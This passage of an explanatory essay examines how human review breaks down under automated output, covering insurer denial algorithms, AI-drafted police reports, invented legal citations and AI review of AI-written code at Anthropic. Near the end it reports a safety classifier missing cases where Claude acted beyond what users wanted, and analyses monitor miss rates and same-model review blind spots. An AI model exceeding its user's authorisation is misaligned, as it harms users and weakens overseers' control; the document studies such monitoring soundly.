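The first important ruling on PxDx came in March 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because medical directors used PxDx to deny claims. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also held that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of California's physician-review law, because doctors could not even oversee the software if they spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

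Drozd had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. He also ruled that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that the system had not handled their claims, citing the lack of PxDx denial letters for them in Cigna's files. The patients said Cigna often hid the system's role, but they had no evidence of this and, like the sub-postmasters, were in a dispute with a company that held the records.

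In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. If they did, the court may have to decide whether checking codes against a policy counts as a medical judgment.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut.

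### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The UnitedHealth lawsuit involves a forecast instead of a fixed list. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, mostly to older people. Some members need rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital. Medicare covers the stay only while the patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only such a facility can provide, so the insurer must keep deciding whether each patient still qualifies.

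The company naviHealth began managing these stays for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in 2020. Its software, nH Predict, uses data on earlier patients to estimate how long a new patient will need to stay. The estimate can help a family plan the patient's return home, but it does not show whether a particular patient is ready to leave. If the software predicts the median stay for similar patients, half of them will still need care when the predicted stay ends.

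Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first named plaintiff in the case, entered a Wisconsin hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth later stopped paying for his care, and appeals on his behalf did not restore the coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms these facts but denies wrongdoing.

The company says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. An Optum spokesperson described it as a guide to the help a patient may need, in a statement quoted in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* by the trade publication Becker's. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities.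 They may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the case individually and decides.

The patients say the software replaced the doctors. The health news site STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, which left coordinators almost no room to respond to a slow recovery if the goal applied to each patient. Individual stays could still vary if managers measured an average over many patients.

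Such a target could affect coverage even if medical directors read every file carefully. According to UnitedHealth, coordinators refer cases to the medical directors. A coordinator under pressure to match the forecast might refer more patients for possible denial, and do so sooner.

### The case in late 2026

Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the patients' legal claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed their claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, so the case now depends on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise about who would make coverage decisions.

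In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict worked and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company also had to produce records of the savings it expected from naviHealth and of how it evaluated and paid the coordinators. She did not require the source code or the underlying data. Without them, the patients will find it harder to test the forecasts, although UnitedHealth could have broken the promise that doctors would decide even if the forecasts were accurate.

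Elkins cited a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the patients' account, but naviHealth took over managing this care at the same time, so the rate alone cannot show how much of the change came from the software.

The patients also argue that members overpaid for insurance that did not provide what UnitedHealth had promised. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The patients objected in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company could have raised it months earlier. Elkins allowed the change on September 1, according to the *Scheduling Order* (2026), and gave the patients until October 14 to name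 their experts. At that point the court had not certified a class or decided whether nH Predict had determined anyone's coverage.

### How a low appeal rate hides errors

When the patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, they alleged that nH Predict had a 90% error rate. They based this figure on their claim that reviewers had reversed more than 90% of the denials patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies the allegations.

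Even if the reversal figure is correct, it covers only the denials patients appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a large bill. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 5% of them, and reviewers reverse 90% of those. The reviewers have found 450 wrong denials and 50 correct ones, but nobody has examined the other 9,500. The error rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5%. A reversal may also rest on medical records the insurer did not have at first, so it does not always mean the first reviewer was careless.

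A low appeal rate can mislead in the opposite direction. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. In the invented example below, patients also appeal 5% of denials, but wrongly denied patients are more likely to appeal than others, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Issued | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
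| Appealed | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Reversed | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The true error rate is 20%. Reviewers reverse 40% of the appealed denials, so judging by appeals alone would make the insurer look twice as inaccurate as it is. But they reverse only 2% of all denials, so an insurer that counted only reversals as errors would understate its error rate by a factor of ten. The other 1,800 wrong denials stand, leaving $630,000 in unpaid bills at $350 each.

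Real reviewers also make mistakes. Van Terheyden's first appeal failed, so a count of successful internal appeals would have missed his case.

A random sample of all denials, appealed or not, would give a better estimate. If independent doctors reviewed 300 of the 10,000 cases, they could usually estimate a 20% error rate to within about five percentage points. They would need the patients' medical records, which would take time and money to get, but far less than reviewing every denial.

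An insurer has little financial reason to pay for such a sample. Howrigon, who had not worked on PxDx, explained the economics from an insurer's point of view: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

### California's SB 1120 and Medicare's guidance

California responded to automated denials with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and amended the physician-review law that Drozd applied to Cigna. The amendment covers artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

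SB 1120 also bars tools that base decisions solely on data about groups of patients. An insurer could not, for example, end a patient's stay only because similar patients had usually left by then. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a doctor could still approve the software's suggestions in a few seconds. To prove it, regulators would need records of what the doctor had opened and read.

State law also has limited force over Medicare Advantage plans, as the UnitedHealth patients found. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, told these plans that they could not end coverage based solely on a predicted length of stay. UnitedHealth could comply with that guidance if its medical directors work as it describes.

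### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has required prior authorization for relatively few services. In January 2026 CMS began testing wider use of it in six states through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) program. Private companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. If a provider does not request approval in advance, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The software can recommend a refusal, but a licensed clinician must make the decision.

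CMS pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save. If a company's share were 10%, for example, refusing a $5,000 procedure would earn it $500. A wrong refusal would earn as much as a correct one, unless the provider or patient got it reversed. CMS planned to adjust the payments based on quality measures, which could reduce the incentive to refuse too many procedures. Those measures would have to cover unchallenged refusals to catch the errors that appeals miss.

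## AI-drafted police reports and court papers

In the insurance cases, software proposed a decision and a doctor approved it. AI now also writes statements that police officers, lawyers and people representing themselves in court sign as their own. Readers take an officer's signature on a report, like a mortgage servicer's on an affidavit, to mean that someone who knows the facts has stated them.

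A police report is often the only official record of an incident. It can influence whether a suspect stays in jail before trial and what plea bargain a prosecutor offers, according to *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025).

### From body camera to signed report

Axon, which dominates the American market for police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes the narrative part of a report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

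1. When the officer stops recording, the system uploads the audio and transcribes it. The officer can request a draft five minutes later.
2. The officer chooses one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
3. The officer can speak or type extra details, which the system does not store.
4. A language model writes a draft of roughly 200 to 800 words, with bracketed placeholders for information missing from the audio.
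5. The officer corrects the draft, fills in the placeholders and types his or her name under a statement vouching for the report.

The model works from the transcript, not the video, so it cannot mention a gesture or a smell that nobody described aloud. Axon advises officers to narrate what they see.

In the standard statement, the officer claims to have reviewed the report in detail and to believe it is "an accurate representation of my recollection", and offers to testify if needed. This claim of personal knowledge is usually better founded than Jeffrey Stephan's, because the officer was there. But departments can let officers draft reports from colleagues' recordings. A newly created user role in Axon's system also lacks permission to watch the footage by default, although its holders can read transcripts and may still use Draft One.

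An officer's memory is also less independent of the draft than the statement implies. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it. Errors in such a report distorted people's memory of the incident. Actively reviewing the report protected them only partly, according to the researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). The effect may be weaker for an officer who saw the events, but the draft could already have changed the memory the officer checks it against.

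### Checks that departments can turn off

Draft One has several features meant to make officers read their drafts or to limit its use. Each department decides which to use.

| Check | Default or choice | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd planted errors that the officer must remove | Optional | The officer can spot them without consulting the recording. |
| Minimum edits, from 10% to 40% of the words | Optional, and may be only a warning | Moving words around counts as editing. |
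| No drafts for felonies or arrests | On, but departments can lift it | The block relies on what the officer enters about the incident. |
| A notice in the report that AI helped write it | Optional | The officer can delete it. |
| Keeping the first draft | Off | The system does not save later versions. |

One of Axon's sample errors is a reference to a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer skimming the draft would notice that but might miss a threat attributed to the wrong person. Both optional reading checks test whether the officer has worked on the text, which is easier to detect than whether the officer has compared it with what happened.

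The ban on felonies and arrests covers the cases in which a mistake could do the most damage. A department that lifts it is deliberately relaxing a safeguard, and can do so with a checkbox. Some departments set stricter limits instead. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida allows Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that requested records from dozens of police agencies in 2025.

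### Why the first draft matters

Suppose a report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture. The first draft would show whether the model or the officer wrote that phrase. If the model wrote it, a defense lawyer can ask whether it inferred the gesture from the audio or from the officer's extra details. Without the draft, the only evidence of who wrote the phrase is the officer's memory.

When EFF published its findings in July 2025, Draft One did not save first drafts. An Axon product manager had explained in a recorded discussion that this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the program to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. The comparison works for revisions of an officer's own writing, but Draft One generates the first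 draft itself, and the changes to that draft are the main record of whether the officer checked it.

Some departments could not tell which reports AI had helped write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. Palm Beach County, which required a notice in each AI-assisted report, found more than 3,000 from about four months. Police in Frederick, Colorado, could search for theirs until they turned off the automatic notice. Axon was tracking the reports internally and gave Frederick a list when asked. It also told Frederick about a bug that had let officers bypass the reading checks at least three times.

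In reply to a human-rights organization's inquiry, Axon said it had built Draft One "to make its use visible at every stage". The user guide describes a log of who requested a draft and who signed the statement, but such a log can't show what the officer corrected. Axon later added the option to keep first drafts, citing new legislation.

One such law is California's SB 524, which has applied since January 2026, according to Local News Matters. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires police agencies to have a policy that every report written partly or fully with AI must disclose that fact, name the program and carry the officer's signature. The officer must verify that the facts are "true and correct", a firmer promise than Axon's statement about recollection. Agencies must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which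 footage it drew on. Under the law, the draft is not the officer's own statement, which presumably makes it harder to accuse officers of changing their story when they have only corrected the AI's draft.

SB 524 does not require officers to watch the footage or spend any minimum time on a draft, but the records it requires make later checks possible. An agency could compare a few hundred first drafts with the final reports and the recordings to estimate how often the model was wrong and how often officers noticed. Mortgage servicers never kept comparable records. The public will mostly be unable to compare the drafts and reports because California exempts police reports from disclosure.

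Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI's help. In September 2026, the Wayne County prosecutor in Michigan urged caution as more departments adopted AI drafting tools, as Jones reported in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (2026). The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use, as Grigg reported that November in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026).

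### Time saved and errors missed

Axon told Proof News that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes per report (*Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*). Independent tests have not found such savings. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial in the patrol division of the Manchester, New Hampshire, police, found no meaningful difference in writing time. Matthew Barter, a lieutenant there, thought officers had spent the time checking and correcting drafts, and that they still had to enter other data by hand. Proof News reports that officers nevertheless strongly believed Draft One had made them more efficient. The ACLU notes that a different tool, which police in Hertfordshire, England, tried for witness statements, added 18.5 minutes per incident.

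The Manchester result is disappointing for a police chief, but mildly reassuring about the safeguard if Barter is right that officers were checking their drafts. EFF's worry that officers will rubber-stamp drafts remains a prediction, but officers in a trial may be more careful than they would be two years later. If a department does start saving 22 minutes a report, it will need to find out whether the drafts have improved or officers have stopped checking them.

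A supervisor normally reviews the report next. In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers gave 92 experienced supervisors a set of 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One, without saying which. The supervisors did no better than a coin flip at guessing which reports involved AI. They rated the AI reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but approved both kinds at the same rate.

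That rate was only about 22%, so these supervisors were not approving reports without scrutiny, but they did not reject more of the reports they considered less accurate. The accuracy finding is not very secure. The researchers compared six ratings, and if those were independent, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least one difference that large by luck. However, all six ratings favored the reports written without AI.

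### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published for public comment a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would set a specific test for some machine-made evidence. The rule would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and the output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. That party would first have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied, whereas the English presumption is that a computer was working properly. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The comment period ended in February 2026, and under the usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

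It would probably do little about AI-drafted police reports. Once an officer signs the draft and testifies to the same facts, the testimony comes from a person, and lawyers usually test it by cross-examination. A defense lawyer would want the AI's first draft to prepare for that.

### Invented citations

Chatbots that draft legal papers sometimes cite cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025). On October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

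These are only the cases in which a court noticed invented citations, so they can't show what share of all filings contain them. Some of the growth may also come from judges and opponents looking harder. Law360 Canada reviewed 111 Canadian decisions and found 211 fictitious citations, but in 54 of the decisions the court had not listed the fake cases, so the real total was probably higher. In 78% of the decisions, people without lawyers had submitted the fakes.

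The database does document a safeguard failing among lawyers. They already had a duty of reasonable inquiry, the same duty Lorraine Doyle violated in the Taylors' bankruptcy, and looking up a case takes minutes.

But mass processing does not seem to be the main reason. In a sample of 114 American cases involving lawyers, Stanford CIS found that the firms were overwhelmingly solo practices or small firms. David Stern's firm, by contrast, filed hundreds of foreclosures a day. More likely, AI made polished briefs easy to produce for lawyers who had little help checking them.

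### More plaintiffs without lawyers

The spread of AI has also coincided with a sharp rise in federal lawsuits by people representing themselves. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 11.33% of the cases brought before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% of those brought afterwards. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, their share was 22.3%. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined a larger set of cases and found a similar rise, concentrated in types of lawsuit that rely on formulaic documents.

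The share had barely changed for years, then began to rise by about three percentage points a year, as one would expect if people were gradually adopting AI. But neither the timing nor the statistical controls prove that AI caused the increase.

Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in the wording of 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Among recent complaints written without a court form, 13.9% showed such signs, after subtracting the rate at which the method flagged complaints from before ChatGPT. Self-represented filings had risen from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, so the increase made up about 35% of recent filings. If the 13.9% applied to all recent self-represented filings, detectable AI drafting could account for less than half of the increase. AI might still have led other people to sue, or helped them in ways that left no trace in the text.

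Total federal civil filings rose only 2.9% after ChatGPT's release, to an average of 37,765 cases a quarter. Florida's foreclosure judges faced far more cases than they could hear, while federal judges have mainly seen a change in who is suing. Cases in which one side has no lawyer can take more of a court's time, but the filing counts don't measure that.

### Are more people being heard?

The complaints with signs of AI cited more legal authorities than the others, but courts dismissed more of them (61.1% against 53.6%) and ended the cases earlier. The people who filed them won no more often. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Joshua Levy as saying, "More people are walking into court, so it seems like access has gone up," but he added that wins by self-represented people remained very rare.

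The higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. AI may have helped people with weak claims file when they would otherwise have given up, which would lower the success rate without harming people with strong claims. A larger share of plaintiffs also appeared to be first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants don't fully explain the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interpreted Shah and Levy's data more hopefully, as a hint that AI is helping people reach court without a lawyer and perhaps even win.

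The strongest argument for AI may be that it could help defendants, which these studies did not examine. Few borrowers facing foreclosure had a lawyer, and many people sued over debts still never respond. If a chatbot helped a borrower answer a motion, attach canceled checks and ask who owned the loan, the plaintiff's claims would be contested in court and an unchecked affidavit would be riskier to file. This benefit is also a prediction, and an invented citation in the borrower's answer could waste the chance to contest the case.

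A bill in New York would ban AI tools from giving legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. The ban might spare the courts some bad filings, but it would leave people who can't afford a lawyer with less help.

### Sanctions and certificates

Courts have mostly responded by punishing false citations and adding duties for people who file court papers. One court ordered a lawyer to pay opponents more than $55,000 for the time they had spent dealing with AI fabrications, and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Bloomberg Government found that American courts had fined at least 24 self-represented people over their use of AI since mid-2023.

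Other courts have required or proposed certificates. A state rule from 2026 requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) describes a broader proposal that would have required every filer to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text.

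Someone who didn't check the citations may not check the certificate either, just as mortgage servicers signed affidavits without checking them. But anyone can test a certificate under the narrower rule, which isn't true of most sworn statements. A judge who can't find a cited case knows at once that the certificate is false. A general promise that a human checked the text is almost impossible to disprove, and a notice that AI was used doesn't show whether anyone checked it.

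There is less evidence that courts have relaxed their own scrutiny. The early dismissals could mean that judges were spending less time on AI-drafted complaints or that the complaints had obvious defects, and we can't tell which from the outcomes alone. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that judges have also made AI mistakes, at a time when a shortage of judges had already created backlogs. A judge's mistake is harder to contain than a lawyer's because a ruling takes effect unless somebody challenges it.

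### Rationing by form instead of content

Courts could also limit how much they have to read. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes rationing by features that a clerk or a simple program can count, such as pages and cited references. Judges lack the time to choose filings by their merits, and letting AI choose would bring back the risk of invented facts.

The proposal starts from a version of the review-time formula. If V is the number of filings, L the time needed to review each one properly and C the reviewers' total time, proper review is possible only while

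V × L ≤ C

If the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity C grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. Adding staff only delays that point. If capacity is otherwise constant and the load grows at an annual rate g, doubling the staff delays it by ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, which is 2.6 years at 30% growth. The self-represented share of federal cases rose by about half in three years, or roughly 14% a year. If the work those cases create kept growing at that rate, doubling the staff assigned to them would give a delay of about five years.

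Naito therefore proposes slowing the flow of filings. Each filing would get a score based on its countable features, and the institution would cap the total score it accepted for review in a given period. People could still submit more, for example after a waiting period tied to their identity. In simulations, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone, but most runs lost that advantage if the deterrent effect wore off within about six years. The simulations used assumed inputs, and Naito presents the scheme as a way to gain time.

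Limits on filings per person would do little about plaintiffs who file only once, and in the federal data, complaints with signs of AI came disproportionately from first-time filers. Counting citations might catch more of those complaints, since they cite more authorities, but it would penalize careful plaintiffs with complicated cases. Anyone using a chatbot could also get around the count by asking for a shorter version.

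Delay also harms some people more than others. Naito argues that the right to submit a filing does not include a right to have it processed immediately, which is reasonable for many disputes over money. But a tenant trying to stop an eviction scheduled for next week would need an exception, and someone would have to read the filing to decide whether it was urgent.

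## When AI output outruns reviewers: software and research papers

Naito has tested rationing court filings only in simulations. Some scientific institutions already ration research papers, and several introduced new or stricter limits in 2026, after AI made papers much easier to write. Software companies have a similar surplus of code, and one, Anthropic, has given much of the checking to AI instead.

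### Why programmers read each other's work

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a "pull request", which shows the proposed change line by line. The change is added to the program, or "merged", only after a colleague has read it, asked for any corrections, and approved it. Automated tests also run, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

Requiring a second person to approve new code helps because programmers tend to overlook their own errors. It also prevents one careless or dishonest employee from altering the product alone, and it means at least two people have read the code. MERS had no such protection when a servicer's employee signed a mortgage over to the servicer.

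But a colleague can also approve a long change after a glance, and the record will look the same as if they had read it carefully.

### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 attributes these figures to an amended securities filing in its brief *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share at more than 80% in May and the typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter at eight times the 2024 level. If the two multiples measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next.

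Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic thought the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions.

However, more lines mean more work for a reviewer, whether or not the lines are useful. Suppose an engineer spent an hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' code. With 45 times as much code and the same number of readers, reading it with the same care would take 45 hours a day. An engineer who still had only an hour could spend 80 seconds on an amount of code that used to take the full hour, close to the 72 seconds that Jeffrey Stephan had for each document at GMAC. This comparison is only rough, since some AI-written code is probably repetitive and quick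 to read.

Anthropic warned that human review will become the bottleneck in developing AI if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Claude's code and Claude's reviews

By mid-2026 an automated Claude reviewer was reading proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they could merge. The company tested the reviewer on past work and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, which suggests that AI review is a valuable addition to human review. But the test left out the bugs that people had caught in time, so it cannot show that AI review is an adequate substitute.

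The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has gone further in saving people's time. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, gave the team's goal as "the minimum amount of human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". A revert undoes a change that the team has already merged. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a post on a programming blog, describes the main checks:

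1. Claude runs the tests, and a separate Claude agent reads the change without the context of the work that produced it.
2. Several agents look for bugs. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts only the findings that survive.
3. A separate security review blocks the merge while any of its findings remain open.
4. The standard automated tests must pass.
5. A classifier, a model that sorts changes by risk, decides how many people must approve the change. The number can be zero.

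One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026), more than any colleague would have the patience for.

From June to September, paddo reports, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, there were still 20% more reverts. The revert rate has the same weakness as the insurers' appeal rate, because it counts only the errors that someone noticed. A change with an undiscovered security hole counts as a success. The rate also doesn't show how many changes a person read or how long they spent on them. If review time keeps shrinking until reverts or incidents increase, faults that take months to appear will already be in the product.

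paddo calls the process a good one but objects that every AI reviewer in it is Claude. This matters because a second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. If one reviewer misses 20% of serious bugs and another independently misses 20%, only 4% get past both. If the second has exactly the same blind spots as the first, 20% still get through. Starting an agent without the earlier context may help it question the author's reasoning, but it is still the same model with the same training.

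In the blogger's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. The logs cover one person's work, and people tend to ask for a second opinion on changes that worry them, so the rate may be higher than it would be across all changes. The logs also don't show how many of those bugs Claude would have found on another pass.

Heavy use of AI also leaves fewer people who know the code. InfoQ reports that the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This was probably true of most large programs before AI, but a person had at least written each part. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

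The team still holds people responsible. Wang states the principle as "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it. The Third Circuit applied a similar principle to Lorraine Doyle when it held her responsible for a motion she had only proofread. Being responsible for a change gives an engineer a reason to look at it closely but doesn't give them the time to do so.

### Asking before each action

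Claude Code also runs commands on its user's computer, where a bad command can delete files or publish private data. By default, it used to ask the user to approve a command before running it. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which said "approval fatigue" had led people to stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

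A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. To tell whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic needed to know how they responded to dangerous commands.

It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the prompt on the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic also ran the same commands past a classifier that decides whether to block an action. The published totals imply these results:

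| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Keeping the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have stopped only six more dangerous commands. The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Asking them less often might therefore have helped, but they missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

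Developers working on their own systems have more to lose than these testers and may be more careful. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is consistent with the test, but users chose between the two modes themselves, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs.

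On August 14, Anthropic began making the classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In late October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier doesn't check edits to files inside the project, since the user can inspect them later in version history.

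Anthropic defends the change partly by arguing that the old check had become a formality. With the prompts on, developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Many had stopped making them, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. For those users, the classifier added a check. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since users at business customers that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests.

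The classifier also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier published tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A later version missed 7% of the simulated attacks in a test with the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12%.

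These rates come from different kinds of tests, so they don't give a single figure for everyday use. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that people review such changes themselves.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. People may pay more attention to a question that comes up rarely and covers a whole task. But users can also reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the higher rate isn't proof that they check plans more closely.

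### arXiv limits each submitter

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before other experts have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. There were 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

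Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators still have to spend time on them, according to the technology reporter 闻乐 (2026). This discourages authors from submitting weak work or slicing one study into several "salami" papers.

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the cap on submissions per person, and the total might have been higher without it. But the cap does not limit total submissions, and about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce October's record without breaking the rule. The blogger telescoper (2026) also pointed out that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not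 to all its authors, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objected to the cap in principle, arguing that it lets moderators' available time determine how much science enters the record each month, when AI tools can take a researcher from question to result in days. The cap does hurt someone with three good papers. But moderators' time is limited, and without a cap the papers would presumably wait in a queue or get less attention.

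### STOC asks authors to explain themselves

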